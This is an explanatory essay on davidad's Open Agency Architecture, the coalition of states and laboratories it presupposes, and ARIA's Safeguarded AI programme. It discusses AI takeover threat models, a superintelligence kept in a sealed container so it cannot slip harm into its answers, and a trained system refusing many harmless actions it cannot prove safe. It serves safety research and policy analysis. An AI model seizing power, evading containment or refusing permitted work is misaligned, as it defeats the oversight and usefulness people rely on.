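# The multilateral coalition assumed by the Open Agency Architecture

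## What the Open Agency Architecture is and where it needs a coalition

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan for building a very powerful AI system whose behaviour people can check by mathematical proof before they switch it on. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, published it in December 2022 on the web forum LessWrong. Humans and AI tools would write a formal description of how the world works and a formal statement of what the system must achieve and must not cause. They would then train the system against that description, prove that it satisfies the statement, and deploy it for a limited time. The system is meant to end the acute risk period, the years during which somebody could build an AI that causes a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.

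The plan assumes that a coalition of states, laboratories and other bodies will do this work and jointly fund, govern and deploy the system. This raises political questions about who the members would be, what they would have to agree on and how they would treat everyone else, which davidad answers in fragments across several documents.

### The question behind the plan

Five days before the OAA post, davidad published a post on what he calls AI neorealism. It opens with a threat model that lists several routes to irrecoverable catastrophe. People might use an AI to destroy the world or take it over, or an AI might seize power itself. AI systems might acquire nearly all means of production through trades that each look innocent, or persuade humans to adopt arbitrary goals. AI-equipped militaries might strike first because their systems cannot make credible promises to one another. Davidad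 assumes something close to the worst case, in which training picks, from several possible systems that would score equally well, the one with the worst implications for human survival. He does not try to block each route separately.

Davidad then asks which strategy would produce an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. This is deliberately narrower than asking how to build an AI that shares human values. He thinks solving that broader problem is probably not on the critical path, given how little time he expects to have.

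The coalition is part of davidad's test of a good strategy, which comes before any architecture. The strategy must be a strong Pareto improvement over the default for an "implementation-adequate coalition", meaning that it leaves every member better off. A coalition is implementation-adequate if the plan takes effect once its members adopt it, and davidad glosses this as roughly a weighted majority of the AI decision-makers who matter strategically. He measures the improvement by what those decision-makers actually want, supposing that they are as well informed as is feasible. He does not give the weights. Presumably he means them to track the power to build or stop dangerous AI, since a majority without that power could not put the plan into effect.

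### Drexler's open agency model

The name comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In the familiar one, a single opaque agent holds its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out, and humans may get only one chance to set the goals correctly. In an open agency, generative models propose many plans, other models criticise and compare them, and task-specific systems carry out the selected plan in small steps, under budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors watch the results. Human organisations already build factories and develop drugs in a similar way. Drexler allows that one very capable model could fill several or even all of these roles.

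Drexler writes only briefly about coordination. He thinks that making catastrophic goals impossible to achieve may require a degree of human coordination that is "difficult to achieve", but not an AI agent that dominates the world. Davidad adopts Drexler's division of roles and makes the coordination a working part of the architecture. His plan also ends in a single top-level policy, which Drexler does not call for and which might spend its first years building infrastructure on a planetary scale. The difference is easy to miss because LessWrong's reference entry, *Open Agency Architecture*, credits the proposal to both men, among others.

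### From world-model to deployment

Davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* describes ten components. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie based on conversations with him, gives the fullest plain-language account of them.

To set the agenda, an AI tool helps "human representatives" agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. According to Kolly and Segerie, the same tool helps stakeholders choose a pivotal process, the course of action that would end the acute risk period. Their two examples are nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot. The plan already needs a coalition at this stage, or at least some body with the standing to send representatives, and davidad does not explain who would appoint them.

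The next component is the world-model, a formal, human-audited description of how the relevant parts of the world behave. AI services called modellers would draft it from data and scientific papers, and humans would review each change as programmers review one another's code. A version-control system, which logs every edit, would record who has approved what, where one party defers to another, and where they agree to disagree, so parties with rival theories can keep both. Infra-Bayesianism, the mathematics behind the model, represents uncertainty as a set of probability distributions and judges a plan by how it fares under the worst of them. Kolly and Segerie expect the model to cover phenomena from quantum chemistry upwards, with different theories at different scales.

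Elicitors, another group of AI services, help people express their goals in the language of the world-model. The result is the specification, the formal statement of what the system must achieve and must not cause. Some elicitors look for loopholes by generating scenarios that satisfy everything written down so far but that humans would still hate. A stakeholder is a party whose goals go into the specification. Stakeholders need not be coalition members, so a coalition of six governments could include the goals of people in countries that never joined.

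Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis that later replaced the OAA draft, gives an example of a specification. Slightly simplified, it reads:

E_ω [ ∃v: Harmed(v, AI acts, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, AI does nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one way in which everything unknown might turn out, v is a person, and E averages over the possibilities. The inequality means that the probability that the system's actions harm somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand. A computer can check this, given a world-model, but people have to choose the definition of harm and the threshold, and members of a coalition may well choose differently.

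Davidad tries to limit how much the parties have to agree on. Most entries in the specification are prohibitions, meant only to limit the worst outcomes and secure a floor, such as everyone keeping access to enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, he expects the specification to protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because it forbids the system to cross the boundaries of a person's body, and cancer happens inside them. Parties with very different ideas of a good society could plausibly sign such a list. The pivotal process also has to go into the specification, and it is harder to agree on, because governments that agree nobody should die in a pandemic may still disagree about releasing nanobots.

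Training then takes place inside the world-model. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and reward, to search for policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The search covers many weightings of the stated preferences, so it produces several candidate policies. A simulator supplies pessimistic cases that show how the current candidate could go wrong.

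A program called a model checker tries to verify each candidate by proving bounds on how it performs against the world-model and the specification. Other AI systems suggest where to look for the proof. A bad suggestion wastes computing time but cannot get a false proof accepted, so nobody has to trust the systems that make the suggestions. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, though for agents trained by reinforcement learning the checks still worked only in simple environments. The proof also holds only relative to the world-model, so it does not cover dangers the model omits.

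A bargaining solver picks one policy as the compromise between stakeholders. They then receive reports on that policy and on where the world is heading without it, and vote on deployment. Kolly and Segerie add older safety techniques at this stage, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. Davidad expects at least one stakeholder to also want some insight into the network's inner workings, even if the proof makes this unnecessary.

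Once deployed, the top-level policy works at a high level of abstraction and assigns concrete tasks to narrow, very short-lived agents. If something malfunctions, the operators can delete the policy and repeat the earlier steps.

### The four hypotheses

Davidad rests the plan on four claims:

- The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis: it is feasible to train a world-model accurate enough to end the acute risk period and still fully understood by some group of humans, in the sense in which humans understand existing science.
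- The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis: there is a human-understandable set of features of possible futures such that keeping all of them near zero makes existential safety highly probable, and doing so is feasible with accessible technology.
- The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis: it could become feasible to train policies whose performance a formally verified checker can bound with high confidence, "soon enough" that switching to this method would be a strong Pareto improvement for an implementation-adequate coalition.
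- The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis: developers can put time limits on reinforcement learning in such a way that high-performing agents avoid lock-in, meaning irreversible control over what comes later.

Davidad finds all four quite plausible and is "pretty confident" of the time-bound thesis. If one of them turns out to be false, he expects people to notice before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe.

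Unlike the other hypotheses, the model-checking hypothesis concerns both algorithms and the interests of whoever controls advanced AI at the time. Even if engineers built a good checker, the hypothesis would be false if the checker arrived too late or if switching to it left an indispensable party worse off. Davidad's assurance about early detection is less reassuring here. If the coalition fails to form, it deploys nothing dangerous, but other developers carry on and the acute risk period continues.

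Davidad also suggests that "the founding coalition" might set the time limit for the top-level policy at some number of decades. Members would weigh the harm of certain kinds of lock-in over that period against the time researchers need to solve alignment more ambitiously. Four months later, Kolly and Segerie give a week as their example of the top-level policy's time limit and describe davidad as optimistic about desiderata that keep the system safe for a few weeks. They warn that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky. The two figures may measure different things, perhaps a short run that the operators renew and the much longer mandate it falls within. No document settles this, and it matters a great deal to a prospective member, because joining a system that stops every week unless its owners renew it is a much smaller commitment than joining one that runs for decades.

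### Reconstructing the coalition from the documents

The OAA post never defines the coalition's membership, charter or budget. It mentions an implementation-adequate coalition, a founding coalition, human representatives and stakeholders, but davidad does not explain how far these groups overlap. The closest thing to a budget is a second-hand report by Kolly and Segerie that he believes the world-model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Readers have to piece together a description of the coalition from four documents, some more authoritative than others.

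- The neorealism post, 15 December 2022. Davidad wrote it, and it contains his only gloss on "implementation-adequate coalition".
- The OAA post, 20 December 2022. This is the primary text for the architecture, but davidad labelled it an early draft and set the quality bar at "probably worth the reader's time".
- Kolly and Segerie's explanation, 19 April 2023. Davidad proofread it and wrote much of the annex, which the two authors edited only lightly. The main text is their understanding of his plan and includes their own criticisms. The annex is closer to his own voice and has most of the governance material, including a roadmap that runs from small research projects to joint commitments by laboratories and then to an international consortium.
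- The *Safeguarded AI* thesis, February 2024. Davidad wrote it as a programme director at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, so it is also the founding document of a publicly funded research programme.

In March 2024 davidad added a note to the OAA post calling the draft "largely outdated" by the ARIA thesis. He no longer uses "OAA" as a proper noun, though he still regards Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture. The note does not address the coalition separately, so it is unclear which of the political assumptions he would still defend.

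In the thesis, Dalrymple keeps much of the architecture's technical design, including the human-audited world-models, the formal specifications and the proofs. He combines them in a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an autonomous AI operate only within agreed limits. He also keeps a role for politics. One part of the programme, the "sociotechnical gate", was to develop ways for diverse stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risk, find bargaining solutions, and decide whether a deployment goes ahead. He included it because he thinks a recipe for AI that provably obeys any specification is itself dangerous if the affected parties have had no say in the specification.

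The scale and form of cooperation did change. The thesis promises a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, and defending humanity against rogue AI becomes one eventual application. Dalrymple hopes that a global scientific consensus on the method would make cooperation stable among the parties developing frontier AI. He still assumes that a safe design would be "multilateralist", with the losers of the race to build it faring almost as well as the winner. But he also describes a shared platform on which several actors verify proofs about one another's AI systems to show compliance with internationally agreed norms. This would allow many systems under many owners, a looser arrangement than a founding coalition with one top-level policy. By May 2026 Nora Ammann, in version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI*, was calling timely international consensus on a gatekeeper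 workflow "less likely", though she kept the research on eliciting and aggregating preferences.

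## Davidad's case that states and laboratories would join

In *AI Neorealism*, his 2022 post on what would count as success, Davidad describes a good strategy as "a strong Pareto improvement over the default (or other) AI strategy profile". In game theory, a strategy profile is a list of what every player does, so his argument for the coalition depends on comparing a situation in which everybody races with one in which a group of the players adopts the plan together.

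Each member of the implementation-adequate coalition must be better off under the plan, judged by its own well-informed preferences. The plan must also beat rival plans, such as a treaty that stops development, if enough decision-makers would prefer one.

The usual test in the field is competitiveness. A safe method is competitive if it requires so little extra time or money, and sacrifices so little performance, that a developer would choose it even while rivals ignored it. Davidad thinks developers could still agree to a plan that fails this test. Suppose two laboratories could each release a dangerous system in one year or a verified one in three. Neither would take the three-year route alone, because the other would release first. Both might still sign an agreement to take it together, since neither would fall behind the other and both would face a lower chance of disaster. Whether each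 would then keep its word is a separate problem. Davidad is optimistic about such negotiations "once such strategies become clear". A strategy that fails his own test seems to him to need "unrealistic governance victories", presumably because somebody would have to force an indispensable party to accept a loss.

### The reasons for joining

The governance annex to Kolly and Segerie's post contains Davidad's fullest account of why anybody would join the coalition. He concedes that OAA is a proposal for governing the deployment of a transformative AI and does not directly govern the research leading up to it, but he argues that it makes governing that research easier.

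Davidad's main reason is that members would know before joining how the coalition would decide what the system does. A government that pools its AI effort with rivals would worry that somebody else will end up controlling the result. Under OAA, the bargaining solver would pick a policy that nobody could improve for one party without making another worse off. He thinks decision-makers will find joining "more palatable" if they can see how this leaves everyone better off than the status quo. Without such a rule, members would have to give up the race before negotiating over the results.

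Davidad says this argument depends on decision-makers believing that, if the race continues, even the winner faces a nontrivial chance of existential catastrophe. A leader who thinks winning is safe has little reason to swap a chance of sole control for a share of joint control. In 2023 davidad described himself as "more optimistic than some" that belief in this danger was already widespread among the people who matter, and he expected others to move far enough toward it.

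He also thinks OAA would be easier to argue for in public than most safety proposals, because it gives people a goal as well as a danger to avoid. Kolly and Segerie agree that an international project is easier to pitch than a slowdown. They add that the plan covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents, which widens its appeal. A government that doubts an AI would ever seize power may still worry about terrorists using one.

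Regulators could also argue from fairness. A state that limits who may train large models normally justifies the limits on technical safety grounds, which companies can dispute. If an OAA-style system accompanied the limits, the state could add that the public would get a say in what the technology is for. Davidad cautions that someone would have to specify who holds the bargaining power, and he mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives only as examples.

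Stakeholders would also have a reason to join before any powerful system exists, because they could use early versions of OAA to decide how to divide research time, money and computing power. They would build a shared model of the situation, simple but more detailed than the intuition that slowing down is good or bad, and look for an allocation that suits all of them. Davidad likens the bargaining mechanism to the S-process, which some philanthropic funders use to divide grants. This is probably the easiest of his reasons to test, because a group of funders could try the method on an ordinary budget.

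The components of OAA need different AI techniques, and davidad guesses that these are spread fairly evenly across the strengths of different laboratories. One company might supply the language models that draft the world-model while another handles the reinforcement learning. He thinks this makes a structure like the Apollo programme or the International Space Station more natural, with many companies and countries contributing parts. An agenda of tuning one artefact would tend to end up more like the Manhattan Project.

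Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is pessimistic about most safety plans, doubts that the technical side will work. But Kolly and Segerie quote him as crediting davidad with "technical hopes plus a plan that is maybe feasible if they do work out". Returning to their post about two years later, one of the two called international coordination "an even bigger bottleneck than I thought", but thought this was true of every other plan as well.

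### Apollo and the International Space Station

Apollo supports only part of davidad's comparison. Galois' *U.S. Government Programs Need Authoritative Sources of Truth Aligned with Multi-organization Workflows* (2023) quotes the historian Stephen B. Johnson, who puts the programme's cost at more than $19 billion up to the first Moon landing and its workforce at 300,000. So a very large number of people in separate organisations can build one system. But they all worked for one government that was racing another, so we can't learn from Apollo how to get rivals to stop racing.

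The International Space Station is a better precedent. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven member states of the European Space Agency signed its governing agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998, according to ESA (1998). Russia had inherited most of the Soviet space programme, so former rivals in the space race built the station together.

The agreement that brought Russia into the International Space Station was made in 1998, thirteen years after the project's first acceptances. Its preamble, reprinted in the Dutch treaty series in Officiële Bekendmakingen (1998), dates the first European resolution on the project to January 1985 and Canada's acceptance of the American invitation to March of that year. The partners had an initial agreement by 1988, but without Russia. The 1998 agreement entered into force only on 27 March 2001, according to the Dutch treaty register Verdragenbank.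 By then the first module had already been launched, in November 1998, according to the Wikipedia article *International Space Station programme*.

The first interval, about three years, is not hopeless for OAA, but that agreement was among allies. Bringing in the former rival took another ten years, during which the Soviet Union collapsed. The Americans and Russians had also practised working together. American shuttles and crews visited the Russian station Mir from 1994 to 1998, according to another Wikipedia article, *Politics of the International Space Station*. Fewer et al. (2025), in *Working with the Enemy*, studied a cross-border partnership amid geopolitical rivalry and found that its members solved problems by creating room to work outside political supervision. Governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power might not allow their engineers that freedom.

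The space station's financial arrangements partly support the main reason davidad gives for joining. *International Space Station programme* puts the cost of the whole programme at about $150 billion by 2010, and the partners agreed in advance how to divide the benefits. ESA says it is entitled to 8.3% of the station's shared resources and 8.3% of crew time, or about 13 hours a week. It also keeps the use of 51% of its own Columbus laboratory, under a barter deal with NASA that covered transport on the shuttle. The partners were more guarded about the costs. Verdragenbank records a French declaration that France's share of common operating costs could not exceed what its national budget procedure allowed, and the United Kingdom signed the agreement but did not at first contribute.

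Control of the International Space Station was easier to divide than control of OAA would be, because the station is built from separate parts. The 1998 agreement sets out each country's jurisdiction and control over the elements it supplies. A coalition could divide the work on a world-model in much the same way, but OAA ends in a single top-level policy, and no member could control its own piece of it. The station is therefore a much stronger precedent for building the system than for running it. Even on the station, power was uneven. *Politics of the International Space Station* explains that NASA signed a separate memorandum with each of the four other space agencies, which put the United States at the centre of the arrangement.

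China was not among the fifteen signatories of the space station agreement, and the division has since deepened. Open Lunar Foundation's *Building Trust Across the Divide* counts 68 countries in the Artemis Accords, the American-led framework for lunar activity, while China and Russia lead a rival project to build a research station on the Moon. The space station's partners didn't need China, but a coalition meant to stop anyone from building catastrophic AI probably would, since China is one of the two leading developers.

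### Whether leaders think winning would be dangerous

The heads of the leading laboratories now say publicly that AI could be catastrophic. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the UN Security Council that AI could endanger humanity as a whole "if managed poorly", and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned it that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*).

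Neither remark quite amounts to davidad's premise, because a chief executive can think that badly managed AI is dangerous and still see winning the race as the safest outcome if he thinks his own company would manage it well. Altman came closer when he attacked that reasoning. In The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*, he warns that a firm or state that trusts only itself with AI can then excuse almost anything it does. He also told the council that AI companies had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. Slowing down is a sacrifice for a company, so where it has happened, it is better evidence of belief than a speech.

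Other executives disagree with one another. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that many laboratories depend on, dismisses predictions of extinction as unscientific in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, finds it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

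Even leaders who share davidad's fear may not want his coalition. According to Zee News, Amodei's proposals to the Security Council begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He then proposes ways for states to verify one another's commitments, common tests for loss of control and misuse, and a system for reporting serious incidents. Companies could accept all of this and keep building their own systems. If decision-makers prefer such an arrangement, OAA fails the "or other" part of davidad's test even though his premise about their beliefs is true.

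Governments disagree more. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the same meeting that nobody could ignore the executives' warnings "because they are right", and promised to make the control of AI central to the G20 when Britain leads it next year. But if davidad's weighted majority gives more weight to those with more power to build or stop dangerous AI, British agreement does not count for much. Borenstein and Peltz report that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took the opposite position, that worries about control are no reason to pause development or create new structures of global governance. The day before, President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

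Trump has since softened his tone. In September he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", but in a television interview in November he said he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports both remarks and mentions that the Democrats had just won the midterm elections, so the change may have more to do with Congress than with a new view of the danger. Arab48's *Trump Plays Down AI Risks and Puts Superiority over China First* (2026), a fuller account, in Arabic, of the same interview, supports this reading. Trump said there that he did not think the risks were as high as some developers claim, and that whoever wins the race will gain enormous power. Asked whether competition with China justified accepting the risks, he answered that China would carry on regardless and that falling behind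 would leave the United States very weak. Trump fears losing the race, which is nearly the reverse of davidad's premise.

Davidad judges the plan by what leaders would want if they were well informed, so a president who underrates the danger does not make it a bad plan. But a coalition has to recruit the president with the views he already holds, and davidad offers no method for changing them. He limits the test to information that could feasibly reach decision-makers. That limit matters here because by November Trump had heard the warnings from the heads of the companies themselves and still thought them exaggerated.

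The beliefs of China's leaders are harder to judge. Beijing has called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), but a government could say that whether or not it feared catastrophe. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, although VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Bessent has also described a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and he expects them to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Both governments apparently see some shared dangers. But Bessent presents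 the dialogue as a way to combine competition with responsible leadership, and neither side has to leave the AI race to take part.

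## The case that the coalition would cost too much and come too late

Leaders who thought that winning the race would be dangerous might still not join davidad's coalition, because they would have to give up a great deal and might finish too late anyway. Kolly and Segerie made this argument in their 2023 post explaining the plan, and readers on LessWrong later added to it.

### A halt of at least a year

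The argument begins with the alignment tax, which is the time, money and performance that developers give up to build AI more safely. Under OAA, nobody can use the system until the world-model, the training and the proof are complete. Kolly and Segerie think the major laboratories would have to agree to stop developing larger and larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. They give no calculation for the one-year figure, so it is only a rough minimum.

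The work also has to start late, because the AI services that draft the world-model would need to be close to general intelligence. Kolly and Segerie say the plan was impossible with the AI of 2023. If AI became good enough to draft the model eighteen months before somebody could build a fully general system, the coalition would have only those eighteen months to negotiate, write the model, train the policy and check it, unless there were a halt. If general AI arrived sooner than expected, or the major laboratories could not all agree, the plan "could fail rapidly".

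Kolly and Segerie say the main technical crux is that the AI needed for the plan may already be dangerous. They treat the ability to write papers good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as the threshold for recursive self-improvement. Past that threshold, AI systems would design ever better successors, and progress might become too fast to control. They think an AI that could write the world-model would be well past it. So the coalition would need "robust global coordination" before it had the system that is supposed to make the world safe, and it could not use that system to enforce the agreement. They thought OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to have AI systems do alignment research, might be more realistic because it could start with weaker models.

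Their ordering of these abilities is a guess. An AI might learn to write formal models before it could do original research. Davidad is also unusually optimistic about how much useful work people can get out of existing models. A reviewer who had discussed the plan with him in person recalled that they disagreed about whether AI systems built before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory for a year without people at more than a tenth of normal productivity. The reviewer was very sceptical. If davidad is right, the coalition could begin modelling earlier, with less dangerous AI, and would have more time.

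### What members would give up

The same reviewer doubted that anyone could win political support for accepting the tax, even if all the technology worked. This objection is separate from doubts about the mathematics, because even a perfect proof-checker would not make its owners willing to wait for it.

The reviewer's main example was a robot factory. The reviewer thought that proving one safe was quite implausible, but that running one was about the least an AI would have to do to be useful. If OAA could not manage it, members would lose far more than a year, because the project would rule out much of what they wanted AI for. Davidad has since given a partial answer in a July 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He suggests proving something much narrower about a factory, for example that its robots make only protective masks. Such a proof is easier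 to imagine, but the factory would be limited to masks, and members may have hoped for a general-purpose one.

How long the tax would last is also in dispute. The reviewer understood OAA as a stable end state because it does not allow AI systems to take over safety research. In 2022, Davidad described it as a "stop-gap" that holds off catastrophe while people work out a more ambitious solution. A temporary tax is easier to accept, although he thought the founding coalition might set the time limit at some number of decades.

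Davidad's own figures suggest a higher price than Kolly and Segerie's year. In version 1.1 of the programme thesis, Dalrymple looks for a path that takes less than fifteen years and yields more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. He also charts how decision-makers might see the bargain:

| | Years of research needed | Profit along the way, as a share of what unconstrained AI would earn |
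|---|---|---|
| What people believed at the time | 30 | 3% |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% |
| What would actually be true after a successful programme | 10 | 20% |

Even on the most favourable row, members would give up four-fifths of the profit for about ten years. These figures are for Dalrymple's limit on how people use superhuman AI, while Kolly and Segerie's year is a halt in training larger models. A government deciding whether to join would have to consider both. A reader of *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a post that presents the thesis, called the 5% condition a "95% safety tax", doubted that it would tempt enough people, and thought the plan would probably need worldwide enforcement as well.

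In the 2026 interview, davidad imagined keeping a superintelligence in a sealed container and letting it answer only questions with a single correct answer, so that it could not slip anything harmful into its choice. He estimated that such tasks account for 5 to 12% of GDP, which he called a lot, but "way less" than people could get from AI without the restriction.

Whether such a price is too high depends on how likely members think a race is to end in catastrophe. A government that put the chance at 50% might gladly give up most of its AI profits for ten years, but it probably would not if it put the chance at 1%. Davidad similarly thinks coordination would be "very easy" if everyone actually believed the risk was 50% or more.

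### Whether the world-model would cost less than a particle collider

Davidad replies that building the world-model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would still cost less than CERN's Large Hadron Collider. To make this believable, Kolly and Segerie point out that people have already built Microsoft Flight Simulator and that sufficiently capable AI systems will be able to code such games quickly. They think reviewing about two million scientific papers, as davidad's plan requires, would be only a bit harder than coding such a game, and only a handful of the papers contain crucial information. The model can also leave out much of science. For example, it doesn't need a unified theory of physics, because the checker would stop the system from interfering with physics experiments.

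One reader of Kolly and Segerie's post, who had years of experience in quantum chemistry, objected to their remark that the model "only" has to cover quantum chemistry and everything above it. Simulating the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Another reader asked about zero-days, software flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. If the world-model has to show that an AI isn't exploiting one, people might have to verify every computer the AI interacts with, and verified computers may cost far more than ordinary ones. The reviewer with the robot factory thought this objection was sound.

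The reply to the second reader was that the world-model does not need to include every flaw. During training, the developers could penalise any action whenever the model cannot rule out that it exploits one, and the AI would learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to check. This would probably make the model easier to build, but the system would also refuse many harmless and useful actions because nobody could prove them safe. The reader who had asked about zero-days still doubted that anything like this could become competitive soon.

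Davidad's 2026 account answers the chemist better. He says a world-model is not a simulator and does not have to predict what every atom will do. Users would instead use it to prove claims, for instance that the probability of three hurricanes happening at once is below 1%. In The Cognitive Revolution, he also expects the proofs to be far too complicated for people to follow, but the scientific assumptions behind them to remain just about comprehensible to scientists as a community.

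However, he thinks auditing those assumptions could take "many thousands or hundreds of thousands" of scientists with AI assistance. At $50,000 each, a hundred thousand scientists would cost $5 billion a year, roughly what the collider cost to build. Five thousand would cost $250 million a year. His claim about the collider is therefore plausible at the lower end of his range and very doubtful at the upper end. Finding the people could also be hard. In 2023 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesianism, said that only three people in the world fully understood the main series of posts on it.

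Money is probably the smallest problem. Even if the world-model cost ten times Davidad's estimate, it would still cost less than the International Space Station. Governments would find it much harder to accept waiting and restricting what AI may do.

Some readers would cut the cost by requiring less rigor. One suggested accepting about 80% confidence in safety, with a less precise world-model and tests in many different simulated worlds, because davidad seemed to be aiming for "infeasible rigor". Kolly or Segerie, returning to the post about two years later, thought the plan might "decay gracefully" into ordinary software engineering without formal proofs. A cheaper plan might attract more members, but they would have weaker evidence for trusting it, and the proof was one of the main things davidad had to offer governments that distrust one another.

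Davidad's other reply is that any failure would show up before deployment. Kolly and Segerie give him credit for this, saying that his plan, unlike OpenAI's, at least does not destroy the world through an AI race if it fails. But if the members stopped for a year and then discovered that the model-checking didn't work, they would have lost a year to everyone who had kept going, so it matters a lot how early they find out. The reviewer wanted davidad to build small prototypes that tested the most doubtful steps first, expecting them to fail and thinking it better to learn that sooner.

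### The roadmap of 2023

The annex to Kolly and Segerie's post gives a four-stage roadmap that assumes everything happens as fast as possible. They graded most of the roadmap in a later review of the post, and events since then allow a fuller check.

Academic research was to begin in the third quarter of 2023. The projects included developing a common mathematical language for world-models, training language models to write in an existing modelling language called PRISM, and using a language model to guide a model checker. Researchers would also build a toy version of the whole approach in a "Super Mario" world, then extend it to electricity grids. Two years later, a large team of mathematicians was working on the common language, and general progress in AI had more or less enabled language models to write PRISM. Nobody had built the toy world, and the review lists the work on heuristics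 for the checker as not done. Neither Kosoy nor a reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under her could work out what the "Super Mario" project was supposed to be. The reviewing author gave the "complete lack" of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such agendas to policymakers more often. ARIA later invited proposals for small prototypes in settings such as Atari games.

The roadmap called for projects inside AI companies by the last quarter of 2023. The reviewing author thought this stage was "no longer meaningful" once ARIA was funding the work. That is too generous, because the stage also had a political purpose. Davidad wanted people with strong reputations inside the laboratories to be working on the idea before he asked their chief executives for commitments. A government grant to mathematicians does not give him those allies.

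Davidad called the laboratories' commitments "the critical thing". He hoped that the laboratories would formally agree in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028, to increase their investment in OAA together. He would first need, among other things, a position paper with "legendary names", introductions to the chief executives and a worked-out bargaining mechanism. The position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, appeared in 2024, and his co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in AI, also became the programme's scientific director. The reviewing author therefore considered this stage "almost here". But the money had come from one government, and no group of laboratories had committed anything. The 2028 deadline has not passed, but davidad himself no longer expects the coordination that was supposed to follow.

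An international consortium was to start building OAA by 2029, with planning from 2024. Dalrymple chose the 2029 date so that the plan would not feel like a slowdown to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Planning did begin on a small scale. In version 1.1 of the thesis, he proposed joint workshops, research visits, working groups and information sharing. He was exploring these particularly with countries whose citizens are exempt from the British security check on foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. The exempt countries are mostly allies of Britain and do not include China, the rival whose membership matters most.

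### What ARIA funded

Safeguarded AI was the closest the plan came to having an institution. When the programme launched, ARIA promised it £59 million over four years (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024), of which the first call for proposals offered £3.5 million. The total comes to about £15 million a year to show that the method could work, which is far too little to build a system for the whole world.

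The programme had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build the language and tools for writing world-models and checking proofs, a machine-learning team would train AI systems to use them, and application teams would try the results on systems such as electricity grids. Dalrymple planned to give the machine-learning work to a single organisation in Britain, with strong security and oversight. Much of its research would have been secret by default, but he wanted to encourage it to partner with similar bodies abroad. This organisation might have become the British member of a later consortium.

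ARIA never chose a team to run it. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, davidad told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and they did. Davidad explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities his workflow needed would arrive soon anyway, which made a team dedicated to producing them much less valuable.

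Faster progress therefore lowered part of the tax, because ordinary commercial models could do work that ARIA had expected to pay for, but it also left states and laboratories less time to agree. Kolly and Segerie warned in 2023 about the shortage of time, but did not foresee that the special machine-learning effort would become unnecessary.

Ammann reports in version 2.0 of the thesis that ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning into the mathematical tools. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity. Its explanation, on the programme's web page, matters for the coalition. The infrastructure projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, which made sense if developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market. By 2026 ARIA considered that hypothesis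 false.

ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure, including the code on millions of Android phones. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI that others have already released. Governments don't need to form a coalition for that, because a company or country that installs verified software benefits even if its rivals do nothing.

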